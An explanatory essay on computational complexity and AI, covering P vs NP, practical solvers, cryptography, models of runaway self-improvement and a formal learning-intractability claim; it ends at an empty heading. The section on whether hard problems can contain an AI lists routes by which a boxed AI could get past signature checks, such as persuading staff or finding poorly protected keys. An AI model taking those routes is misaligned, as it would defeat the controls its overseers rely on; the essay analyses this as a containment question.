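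A proof that P = NP might also have no practical use. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who thinks P may equal NP but doubts that a proof would help much, since it might not reveal a usable algorithm. Levin described an explicit algorithm in 1973. It runs every program in parallel, gives longer programs exponentially smaller shares of the time, and checks their outputs. If P = NP, this search finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, that program gets only about one step in every 2^1000.

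### Solving large instances exactly

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues have found provably shortest tours of tens of thousands of places. In 2016 they worked out a walking tour of 24,727 UK pubs. They later extended the list to 49,687 pubs and found a shortest tour of 63,739,687 metres. The number of possible tours is about 3 followed by 211,761 zeros, far too many to check one by one.

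Proving that a tour is the shortest requires a lower bound on the length of every tour. A simple way to get one is to draw a disc around each town so that no two discs overlap. Every tour must reach the centre of each disc and leave again, so it is at least twice as long as the sum of the radii. For example, three towns that are 3, 4 and 5 km apart leave room for discs with radii of 1, 2 and 3 km. Twice their sum is 12 km, which is exactly the length of the tour.

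Choosing the best radii is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. With thousands of places, discs alone usually give too low a bound, so programs raise it by drawing bands around groups of places, adding other constraints, and splitting the remaining possibilities into cases. If the bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far, that tour is optimal. This is not guaranteed to happen in a reasonable time for every list of 49,687 places.

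SAT solvers, which are programs that solve satisfiability problems, have made similar progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the formulas they work on come from tasks such as checking that the requirements for a conference schedule or a circuit board are consistent. Solvers can often handle practical formulas with tens of thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of clauses, and sometimes millions.

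They do this by learning from failed guesses. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (x or y or z) and (x or y or not z), and the solver sets x and y to false. The first clause then requires z to be true and the second requires it to be false. The solver records a new clause, (x or y), so it never tries this combination again. If the formula has 100 variables, that clause rules out a quarter of the 2^100 assignments.

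Some formulas defeat this method even though people find them easy. One family encodes the claim that 51 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 50 holes, or 101 pigeons when there are 100. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any refutation built from the kind of steps that standard solvers record must grow exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that can also count avoids this difficulty. Developers of package managers, which choose compatible versions of software libraries, had a milder form of the same problem. They found general SAT solvers too slow, so some wrote their own with shortcuts specific to the task.

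### Settling for a good approximation

Cook and his colleagues also computed a tour of more than two million stars that is 28,884,456 parsecs long (a parsec is about 3.26 light years). They proved that it is at most 683 parsecs, or about 0.0024%, longer than the shortest tour.

The shortest tour is easier to approximate when the places are on a flat map and distances are measured in straight lines. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can then find a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest length, although the running time rises steeply as the percentage falls.

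If the distances can be any numbers, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP. The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, deciding whether a route along the links of a network can visit all n points once and return to the start. It gives linked points a distance of 1 and all other pairs a distance of 1,000n. If the route exists, the shortest tour has length n. If not, every tour uses at least one long step and is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would therefore reveal whether the route exists.

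Even for 3-SAT, approximation algorithms can guarantee only so much. A clause with three different variables rules out only an eighth of the assignments, so random guessing satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would establish similar limits for many other problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, Lean has checked the proof, but specialists were still studying it in late October.

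These limits apply to guarantees that cover every input. On the inputs people actually have, an algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.

### Typical inputs

Protein structure prediction shows how different those inputs can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In one simplified model, the chain is a string of black and white beads on a grid, and the task is to fold it so that as many black beads as possible are next to each other. Even this problem is NP-hard, and some people concluded from such results that computers would never predict protein shapes well.

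On 30 November 2020, Google's AI company DeepMind announced a version of its neural network AlphaFold that predicts protein shapes from amino-acid sequences almost as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. DeepMind later released about 200 million predicted structures. This does not contradict the hardness result. Evolution has selected proteins that fold reliably, often within seconds, because a chain that took exponentially long to fold would be useless to a cell. AlphaFold learned from the known structures of such proteins. It doesn't solve the bead puzzle for every possible chain, and it cannot guarantee that a given prediction is right.

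Practical formulas may be easy for a similar reason. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2024) lists "backdoors" among several explanations for why hard problems are often manageable. A backdoor is a small set of variables that, once assigned values, makes the rest of the formula easy to solve. If a formula with 10,000 variables has a backdoor of 20, a solver that knows those 20 variables needs to try only 2^20 settings, or about a million.

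Randomly generated inputs can be hard. A random 3-SAT formula with two clauses per variable usually has many solutions, and one with 20 clauses per variable has so many constraints that contradictions turn up sooner. The hardest formulas lie in between, at around 4.27 clauses per variable, where the chance that a solution exists drops abruptly from almost 1 to almost 0. So a program's performance depends heavily on where its inputs come from.

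### Playing well without playing perfectly

Perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time under the rules described earlier, so even P = NP would not give a fast algorithm for it. Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. P = NP would still help in searching for an efficient chess program that beats every slightly smaller one, if such a program exists.

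Computers became stronger than any human at both games without either kind of breakthrough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twenty years later DeepMind developed AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, it explores possible continuations and estimates who is ahead at the end of each one. The search favours moves that its neural network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

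Neither AlphaZero nor anyone else has determined whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess. A program can also be very strong against ordinary opponents and still have weaknesses. By 2023 researchers had trained a program that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. It steered KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, although it played poorly enough overall to lose to human amateurs. When an opponent searches for a system's weak points, the system performs closer to its worst case.

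### Five possible worlds

P ≠ NP alone therefore leaves open how often hard instances come up and whether people can produce them on purpose. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds with different answers to these questions, and illustrated them with a teacher who wants to give the young Carl Friedrich Gauss a problem he cannot solve. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) presents the worlds in order of increasing hardness.

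| World | What is true of NP problems | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | Some instances are hard, but typical ones are easy | Find a hard problem only by spending about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | Defeat Gauss, but without being able to show the class an answer |
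| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Set a hard problem and know the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss listens |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. One-way functions are enough for some kinds of cryptography, such as encrypting messages with a key that both sides already share. Public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate in secret, seems to require more than one-way functions.

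P ≠ NP is true in Heuristica, but it would hardly limit an AI, which could solve almost every instance it came across. In Pessiland, an AI would face many problems it could not solve, and people could not even use that hardness to make secure codes. Most researchers believe we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it, or even shown that P ≠ NP would rule out Heuristica. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes attempts to make progress through meta-complexity, which studies how hard it is to determine how hard problems are.

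### Optiland

Impagliazzo's worlds involve a trade-off. A fast method for solving all NP problems, even if only on typical inputs, would also break codes, because anyone can check a proposed decryption by encrypting it again and comparing the result. Fortnow argues that in practice people are getting most of the benefits while codes remain secure, a situation he calls Optiland. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he credits AI and other advances in computing for this.

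Optiland is compatible with Cryptomania because the two describe different problem instances. Cryptographers design their problems to be hard, and other experts spend years trying to break them before anyone relies on them. Problems from biology, logistics or language aren't designed to be hard, and they often contain patterns a program can learn.

Automated proof has also improved since Fortnow first wrote about Optiland in 2020. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 open mathematical problems in 2026 and released claimed solutions to roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours of heavy computation per problem. This is part of what Gödel asked for, but a fast algorithm for NP would always either find a proof of a given length or establish that none exists. When the model fails, a short proof may still exist.

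Fortnow returned to the idea on 4 November 2026 in "Another Step Towards Optiland", a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's *Computational Complexity* (2026). It opens with a joke from 2000 about what would happen if someone proved P = NP. In the usual version, that person would also win the other Millennium Prizes, because the algorithm would find the remaining proofs. AI companies have since announced solutions to two of those problems without any such algorithm. The first, covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The second is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who used its Claude model. The Block reported that other researchers had checked the proof by computer by 27 November, but that academic review was continuing.

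Fortnow also sees disadvantages. He compares computational difficulty to friction, which slows people down but lets them walk. Predicting someone's preferences from their purchases, searches and movements used to be too difficult, which gave people some privacy. Now that computers can do it, he argues, only laws and responsible companies can protect that privacy.

### What quantum computers would add

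A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Describing the state of 53 qubits can take 2^53 numbers, but measuring the qubits gives only one outcome. A quantum computer therefore can't simply try every solution at once and report the right one. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes wrong answers cancel out, so that the right one is likely to appear.

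In 1994, Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time. A large enough quantum computer could therefore break much of the public-key cryptography used on the internet. However, factoring has a special mathematical structure, and researchers do not expect it to be NP-complete.

For a search with no known structure, Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possibilities. With 100 on-off variables, this reduces 2^100 steps to about 2^50. If each step were as fast as on an ordinary computer, the search would take days instead of trillions of years. With 200 variables, however, it would again need about 2^100 steps. Provably, no quantum algorithm that only tests candidate solutions can do substantially better. Quantum algorithms that exploit the structure of NP-complete problems might, but most researchers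 doubt that any of them can solve those problems in polynomial time.

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, reject the idea that quantum computers could go beyond Turing machines and so lead to superintelligence. They are right that quantum computers can't compute anything a Turing machine can't, since an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one if it has enough time and memory. They also find no evidence that intelligence depends on quantum effects. Quantum speed-ups could still be useful to an AI, for example in simulating molecules and materials.

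### Does any hardness survive the workarounds?

*10 quick takes about AGI*, an essay on an online forum, claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI or humans can do. It points out that hardness results are mainly about exact, general solutions to problems of growing size. An AI can exploit regularities in a particular instance, use an approximation or a randomised method, or avoid the problem. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar case in reply to claims that complexity rules out runaway self-improvement.

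The examples above support much of this argument, but its conclusion is too strong. A problem's complexity class is still useful evidence about how much computing it will take. Because sorting n names takes about n log n steps, we can expect a computer to sort a million names easily. If a planned AI system has to solve large, unstructured instances of an NP-hard problem exactly, its developers have good reason to change the plan.

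Worst-case hardness also matters when someone needs a guarantee. A company may want to know whether any input can make its neural network produce a particular dangerous output. This question is NP-complete for networks built from a common type of unit. Testing typical inputs does not answer it, because the dangerous output may come only from rare ones.

The workarounds do worst in cryptography. AES, a widely used cipher, can use a randomly chosen 256-bit key, which has 2^256 possible values. An approximate solution is useless, because decrypting with even one wrong bit in the key produces gibberish. Typical instances are no easier than the rest, since all keys are meant to be equally hard to find. Even Grover's quantum algorithm would need about 2^128 steps.

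This protection depends on more than P ≠ NP. The Block reports that a proof of P ≠ NP would not make Bitcoin safe, because someone could still find a fast algorithm for the specific problem behind its signatures. Cryptographers have no proof that any practical cipher is hard to break, and they trust the ones that have survived many attempts to break them.

AI systems have now taken part in those attempts, with some success. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, that it had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. On 30 November it released a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two US encryption standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for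 keys far larger than anyone uses. Researchers who had reviewed the work told NPR that an attack using the algorithm would need at least 2^1000 qubits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that at the key sizes in use the algorithm needs much more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

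Two days later, US agencies made a potentially more serious announcement. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms affected, and said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", a phrase also found in PJ Media's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell whether an AI found a flaw in one scheme or a method that threatens many. The announcement makes Fortnow's June description of Optiland, with its unbreakable codes, less certain.

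One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, would remain secure even if P = NP. It combines the message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same encrypted text, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell which message was sent. The one-time pad is hard to use in practice because both sides must already share a secret key as long as all the messages they want to send combined.

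In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, the essay's author accepts that some ciphers may resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter much if it could achieve its aims in other ways. Successful attacks on encrypted systems usually exploit faulty software, weak random numbers or human mistakes rather than breaking the cipher itself. But if the owner of an encrypted file has destroyed the only copies of the key and the unencrypted original, an AI could read the file only by breaking the cipher.

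## Does computational complexity rule out runaway self-improvement?

No theorem in complexity theory rules out runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. Whether it happens depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find and how much extra research each improved system can do, and complexity classes determine neither. The most detailed measurement so far suggests that the pace of progress at one AI company roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, largely because of AI, but it cannot show whether the pace will keep rising.

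In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that could outdo every person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added that each generation of machines might take less time to build than the one before. AI researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement.

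### The argument from the cost of design

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay first published in early 2014, that a sudden explosion of this kind would almost certainly not happen, because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. His main example was computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet exact calculations were still impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximate methods took about N² steps for a system of size N. Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow in a similar way.

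Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence N can do N units. Suppose also that a team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2. The AI can do 2 units of work, enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. In the original essay, Naam concluded that this successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Repeating the calculation for each later successor gives 1.19, then 1.09, and eventually close to 1.

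This calculation contradicts its own starting assumption. By the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could have designed only a mind of intelligence 1, not 2. Naam corrected the mistake in the updated essay. If the team managed to build a mind of intelligence 2, it must have done 4 units of work. An AI twice as able can do 8 units in the same time, so it can design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is about 40% above its own. The next gain is 19%, and no later AI exceeds twice the first one's intelligence.

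Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's, plotted how the outcome changes with the assumed difficulty. The table below shows the outcome under four such assumptions. In each case, the team has intelligence 1, its first AI has intelligence 2, and every later generation has as much time as the team had.

| Cost of designing a mind of intelligence N | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
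| Proportional to N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |
| Proportional to N² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Proportional to N³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Proportional to 2^N | 2 | 3 | 3.58 | 3.84 | 4 |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the work required grows linearly or very close to it. But the table also shows that the type of growth reveals little at this scale. The exponential rule allows faster progress than the quadratic one because 2^N is smaller than N² for every N between 2 and 4, and both lead to the same limit. Complexity classes describe behavior at large N, and in this example N never gets past 4.

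### What the calculation assumes

Naam assumes that each generation must do the full N² units of work, as if it had to rediscover everything its predecessors knew. An AI that starts from its own design has to do only the work needed to improve it. The first AI can then add 8 units of work to the 4 that went into building it, enough for an intelligence of √12, or 3.46. The following generations reach 5.08, 6.80 and 8.57. The gain per generation approaches 2, so intelligence grows steadily and without limit but does not explode.

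He also keeps the hardware fixed. If an AI's computing power instead grows in proportion to its intelligence, the first AI has twice the team's ability and twice its hardware, so it can do 16 units of work and design a mind of intelligence 4. That mind designs one of 8, which designs one of 16. Intelligence doubles with every generation, even though each design still starts from scratch and takes N² units of work.

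Finally, the calculation needs a unit of intelligence. In chemistry, N is the size of the system, but doubling a mind's intelligence is not the same as doubling the number of atoms in a molecule. In Baumbart's graph, intelligence is defined as the ability to do AI research, so a mind of intelligence 2 does twice as much research as a mind of intelligence 1. This definition gives the exponent a meaning, but its value has to be measured, because no theorem about chemistry or route planning provides it.

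### When growth speeds up and when it slows down

Economists use a more flexible model for research that builds on earlier results. Let A be the ability of the best AI and E the amount of research effort. Progress then follows the equation

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises and c is a constant. The number β measures how much harder improvements become as A rises. If β is 0, a given effort always raises A by the same percentage per year, and if β is larger, the percentage falls. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

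If AI systems do the research, E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate therefore rises as A grows if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is less than β.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If β is 0.25, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years. If β is 0.75, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes almost five years. In that case A still grows without limit, but there is no runaway.

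*The AI explosion might never happen* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson describing the same two possibilities for AI software. He measures software by how much computation 2020 methods would need to match one operation today. Even on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of this measure comes faster than the last if the returns to research exceed a threshold, and slower if they fall below it. He expects returns to worsen before growth becomes infinite, so even explosive growth would eventually slow down.

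Between the two cases, when λ equals β, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. The essay *Why AI may not foom* derives this result from the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the work required grows as N², as in Naam's model, and each generation does only the work needed for its own improvement, then λ = 1 and β = 2, and growth is linear.

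Naam also cites Intel, which employed tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. The time needed for each doubling nevertheless stayed roughly constant, so this was a feedback loop without an explosion. But people did much of Intel's research, and better chips did not proportionally increase their number or ability. The example is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if research effort did grow in proportion to A.

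A problem's complexity class doesn't determine β. Suppose that improving an AI means solving a problem with n variables that takes 2^n steps. If ability equals n, reaching ability A takes 2^A steps. If each extra variable raises ability by 41%, it takes about A² steps. If each extra variable quadruples ability, it takes only √A steps. The problem takes exponential time in all three cases, which differ only in how much each extra variable raises ability. The class also doesn't determine λ, which depends on how well many researchers or copies of an AI can divide up the work.

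Using complexity theory to forecast AI progress therefore requires connecting problem size to ability. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed using the theory to predict how fast AI could pass human level in different kinds of cognition. The project was recommended for a $24,950 grant, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023).

### Walsh's arguments

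In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his arguments is that even exponential improvement brings only slow progress on some problems. If computers double in speed every year, a method that takes 2^n steps can handle an input just one unit longer each year in the same time. Trying every order of n stops on a route takes n! steps (1 × 2 × ... × n), so going from 20 stops to 21 takes more than four years of such progress, and from 100 to 101 more than six. Greater speed also cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

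Walsh acknowledges that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI often uses rules of thumb that work well in practice. But he argues that those rules have limits too, so even a superhuman AI will be unable to solve some classes of problem well. That is probably true, but it would slow self-improvement only if designing better AI required solving such problems.

His argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on complexity classes. If an AI's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the AI can improve forever without doubling its intelligence, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. But diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, ... also shrink towards zero, yet their total eventually passes any number.

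Walsh also points out that whether growth counts as a runaway depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. Another of his arguments, which he considered among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability at it. In 2016 he observed that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. AI systems have since begun to help with AI research, which weakens that argument.

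### Do small advantages have small consequences?

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs a broader argument that he finds in Naam and others. It has five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
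4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.

If all five premises are true, neither the best AI nor all AIs together would have much effect on the world. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers every premise questionable or false. He answers the first by listing ways around worst-case hardness, such as approximation. He also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect methods than people.

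Better code and specialised hardware can make a program thousands of times faster without changing its complexity class, and an AI could also acquire more computers. These gains let an n² method handle much larger inputs, but a method that takes 2^n steps can handle only slightly larger ones. Gwern's objection is therefore strong against Naam's N² and much weaker against truly exponential running times.

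His case against the fourth premise is more convincing. Winning a race by a fraction of a second can be worth as much as winning by a minute. A delivery company that makes its routes 1% or 2% cheaper gains a lot if its profit margin is only a few percent. In 2016 the best chess program had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. That difference gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as the chance of winning, the program would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time.

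Small advantages in accuracy also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time, while an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step does so 90% of the time.

Gwern uses an example from biology to show that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times as intelligent as a mouse, so extra neurons seem to bring diminishing gains, yet humans have transformed the planet. AI systems also have an advantage unrelated to computational complexity, because copying a program takes hardly any time, while training a human Go champion takes years.

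These objections show that complexity does not make AI unimportant, but they do not show that self-improvement will be explosive, and evolution took a very long time to get from mice to humans. Naam wrote that digital minds were possible and would be "a big deal", and denied only that they would improve themselves in a sudden leap. Gwern replies that an AI could become dangerous without endless growth if its intelligence levelled off well above the human level. The novelist William Hertling, an early critic, compared the question in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) to estimating the number of civilisations in the galaxy, because the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

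### Can hard problems contain an AI?

Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, sees computational complexity as a source of safety. In his Pebblebed essay, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he observes that no definition of intelligence is precise enough to prove theorems about. Hardness does have such a definition, and it applies to every possible solver. Adams argues that hard problems will limit an AI just as they limit people, however intelligent the AI is.

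He proposes that anyone who wants to put obstacles around AI should build them from computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do. He admits he has no method for turning cryptography into AI safety. His main aim is to raise the standard of argument. He wants a case at least as rigorous as complexity theory before governments nationalise the AI industry or ban branches of research.

The point about definitions is good, and it counts against Naam's N² as much as against predictions of an explosion. But Adams assumes more about hardness than the theory has established. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and Adams overstates the agreement when he writes that "all serious people studying the question" believe it, since Donald Knuth thinks P may equal NP. Even a proof would not establish how hard it is to solve the particular instances an AI would face.

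Attackers also tend to break real security systems without solving the hard problem those systems rely on. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency used, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. The agency intercepted computers in the post to add hardware, tapped cables between data centres, obtained keys through legal orders or break-ins, and had weaknesses built into software, none of which required a fast way to factor numbers.

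The same would apply to a box for an AI. Suppose a laboratory's machines will run a new training job only if it carries a valid digital signature from a member of staff. Forging the signature may be infeasible for any AI. But the AI could persuade someone to sign, find the signing key on a poorly protected computer, or use a machine that doesn't check signatures. The hard problem prevents only forgery, so the laboratory still has to find and close the other routes.

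### Evidence on AI speeding up AI research

If arguments about complexity cannot settle the question, the evidence has to come from AI research itself. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the AI company Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its models were doing too well on the test tasks for the scores to show further gains. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's September document on its Opus 5.5 model put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a later one on its Haiku model put it at about 1.7 times.

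The most detailed study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and draws on internal data and staff interviews collected over about eleven weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

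METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true speed-up on well-specified tasks could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

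Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

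Other measures give much higher figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. In a March survey of 130 employees, also reported there, the median estimate was that output had risen fourfold. Anthropic thought both figures were too high. In informal polls in October, staff estimated a gain of about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

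The gap between these figures and 1.9 shows how hard it is to estimate λ. If research effort had risen fourfold and nothing else had changed, λ would be about 0.46, because 4^0.46 is about 1.9. If effort had risen twelvefold, λ would be about 0.26. Both values would be too low if improvements had also become harder to find.

In September 2026, before METR's study, Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writing that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He pointed to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Its models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, one leading model had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. In the Anthropic data that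 Naam examined, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's results count against that claim, at least for Anthropic, partly because they include unreleased models. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that this argument fails when internal models are included.

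Naam's argument about diminishing returns has held up better. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth model, that means β is greater than 0, but an explosion is still possible as long as λ is larger than β.

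Others expect the acceleration to continue. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

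A single doubling of the pace of progress could be followed by either a slowdown or further acceleration. An AI that cannot do a research task adds nothing to it, so when models first become good enough for many tasks at once, research effort can jump far more than their ability does. With λ at 0.5, a fourfold jump in effort would double the pace of progress even if β were 0.75. Once AI was helping with most tasks, effort would grow only in proportion to ability. Progress would then slow down again if β were 0.75, but keep accelerating if β were 0.25. Telling these cases apart will take separate measurements of research effort, computing power and results over several more generations of models.

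## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be reached by learning?

No one has proved that human-level AI cannot be reached by learning. The most direct attempt at a proof shows only that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can learn every pattern that a small, fast program could produce. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the patterns such methods fail to learn.

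Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to "formally prove" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a computer could reproduce it in principle, but they conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

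### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Her conditions are far better than any real engineer's. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. Of all the possible behaviours B, only those in a smaller set B_s are human-like in situation s.
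- The engineer draws examples, each a situation paired with a behaviour, from a distribution D.
- From the examples, her method must produce a program A that is at most K bits long.
- A succeeds if, for a random situation s from D, the probability that A(s) is in B_s is at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).
- The method must produce a successful program with probability at least δ(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The margins ε(n) and δ(n) only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. When n is 100 and both margins are 1/n, a method passes if one run in a hundred gives a program that beats guessing by one percentage point. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this low standard to strengthen the result, since a more demanding version of the problem could only be harder.

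They also allow the assumption that every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the program rather than running it.

### How the proof works

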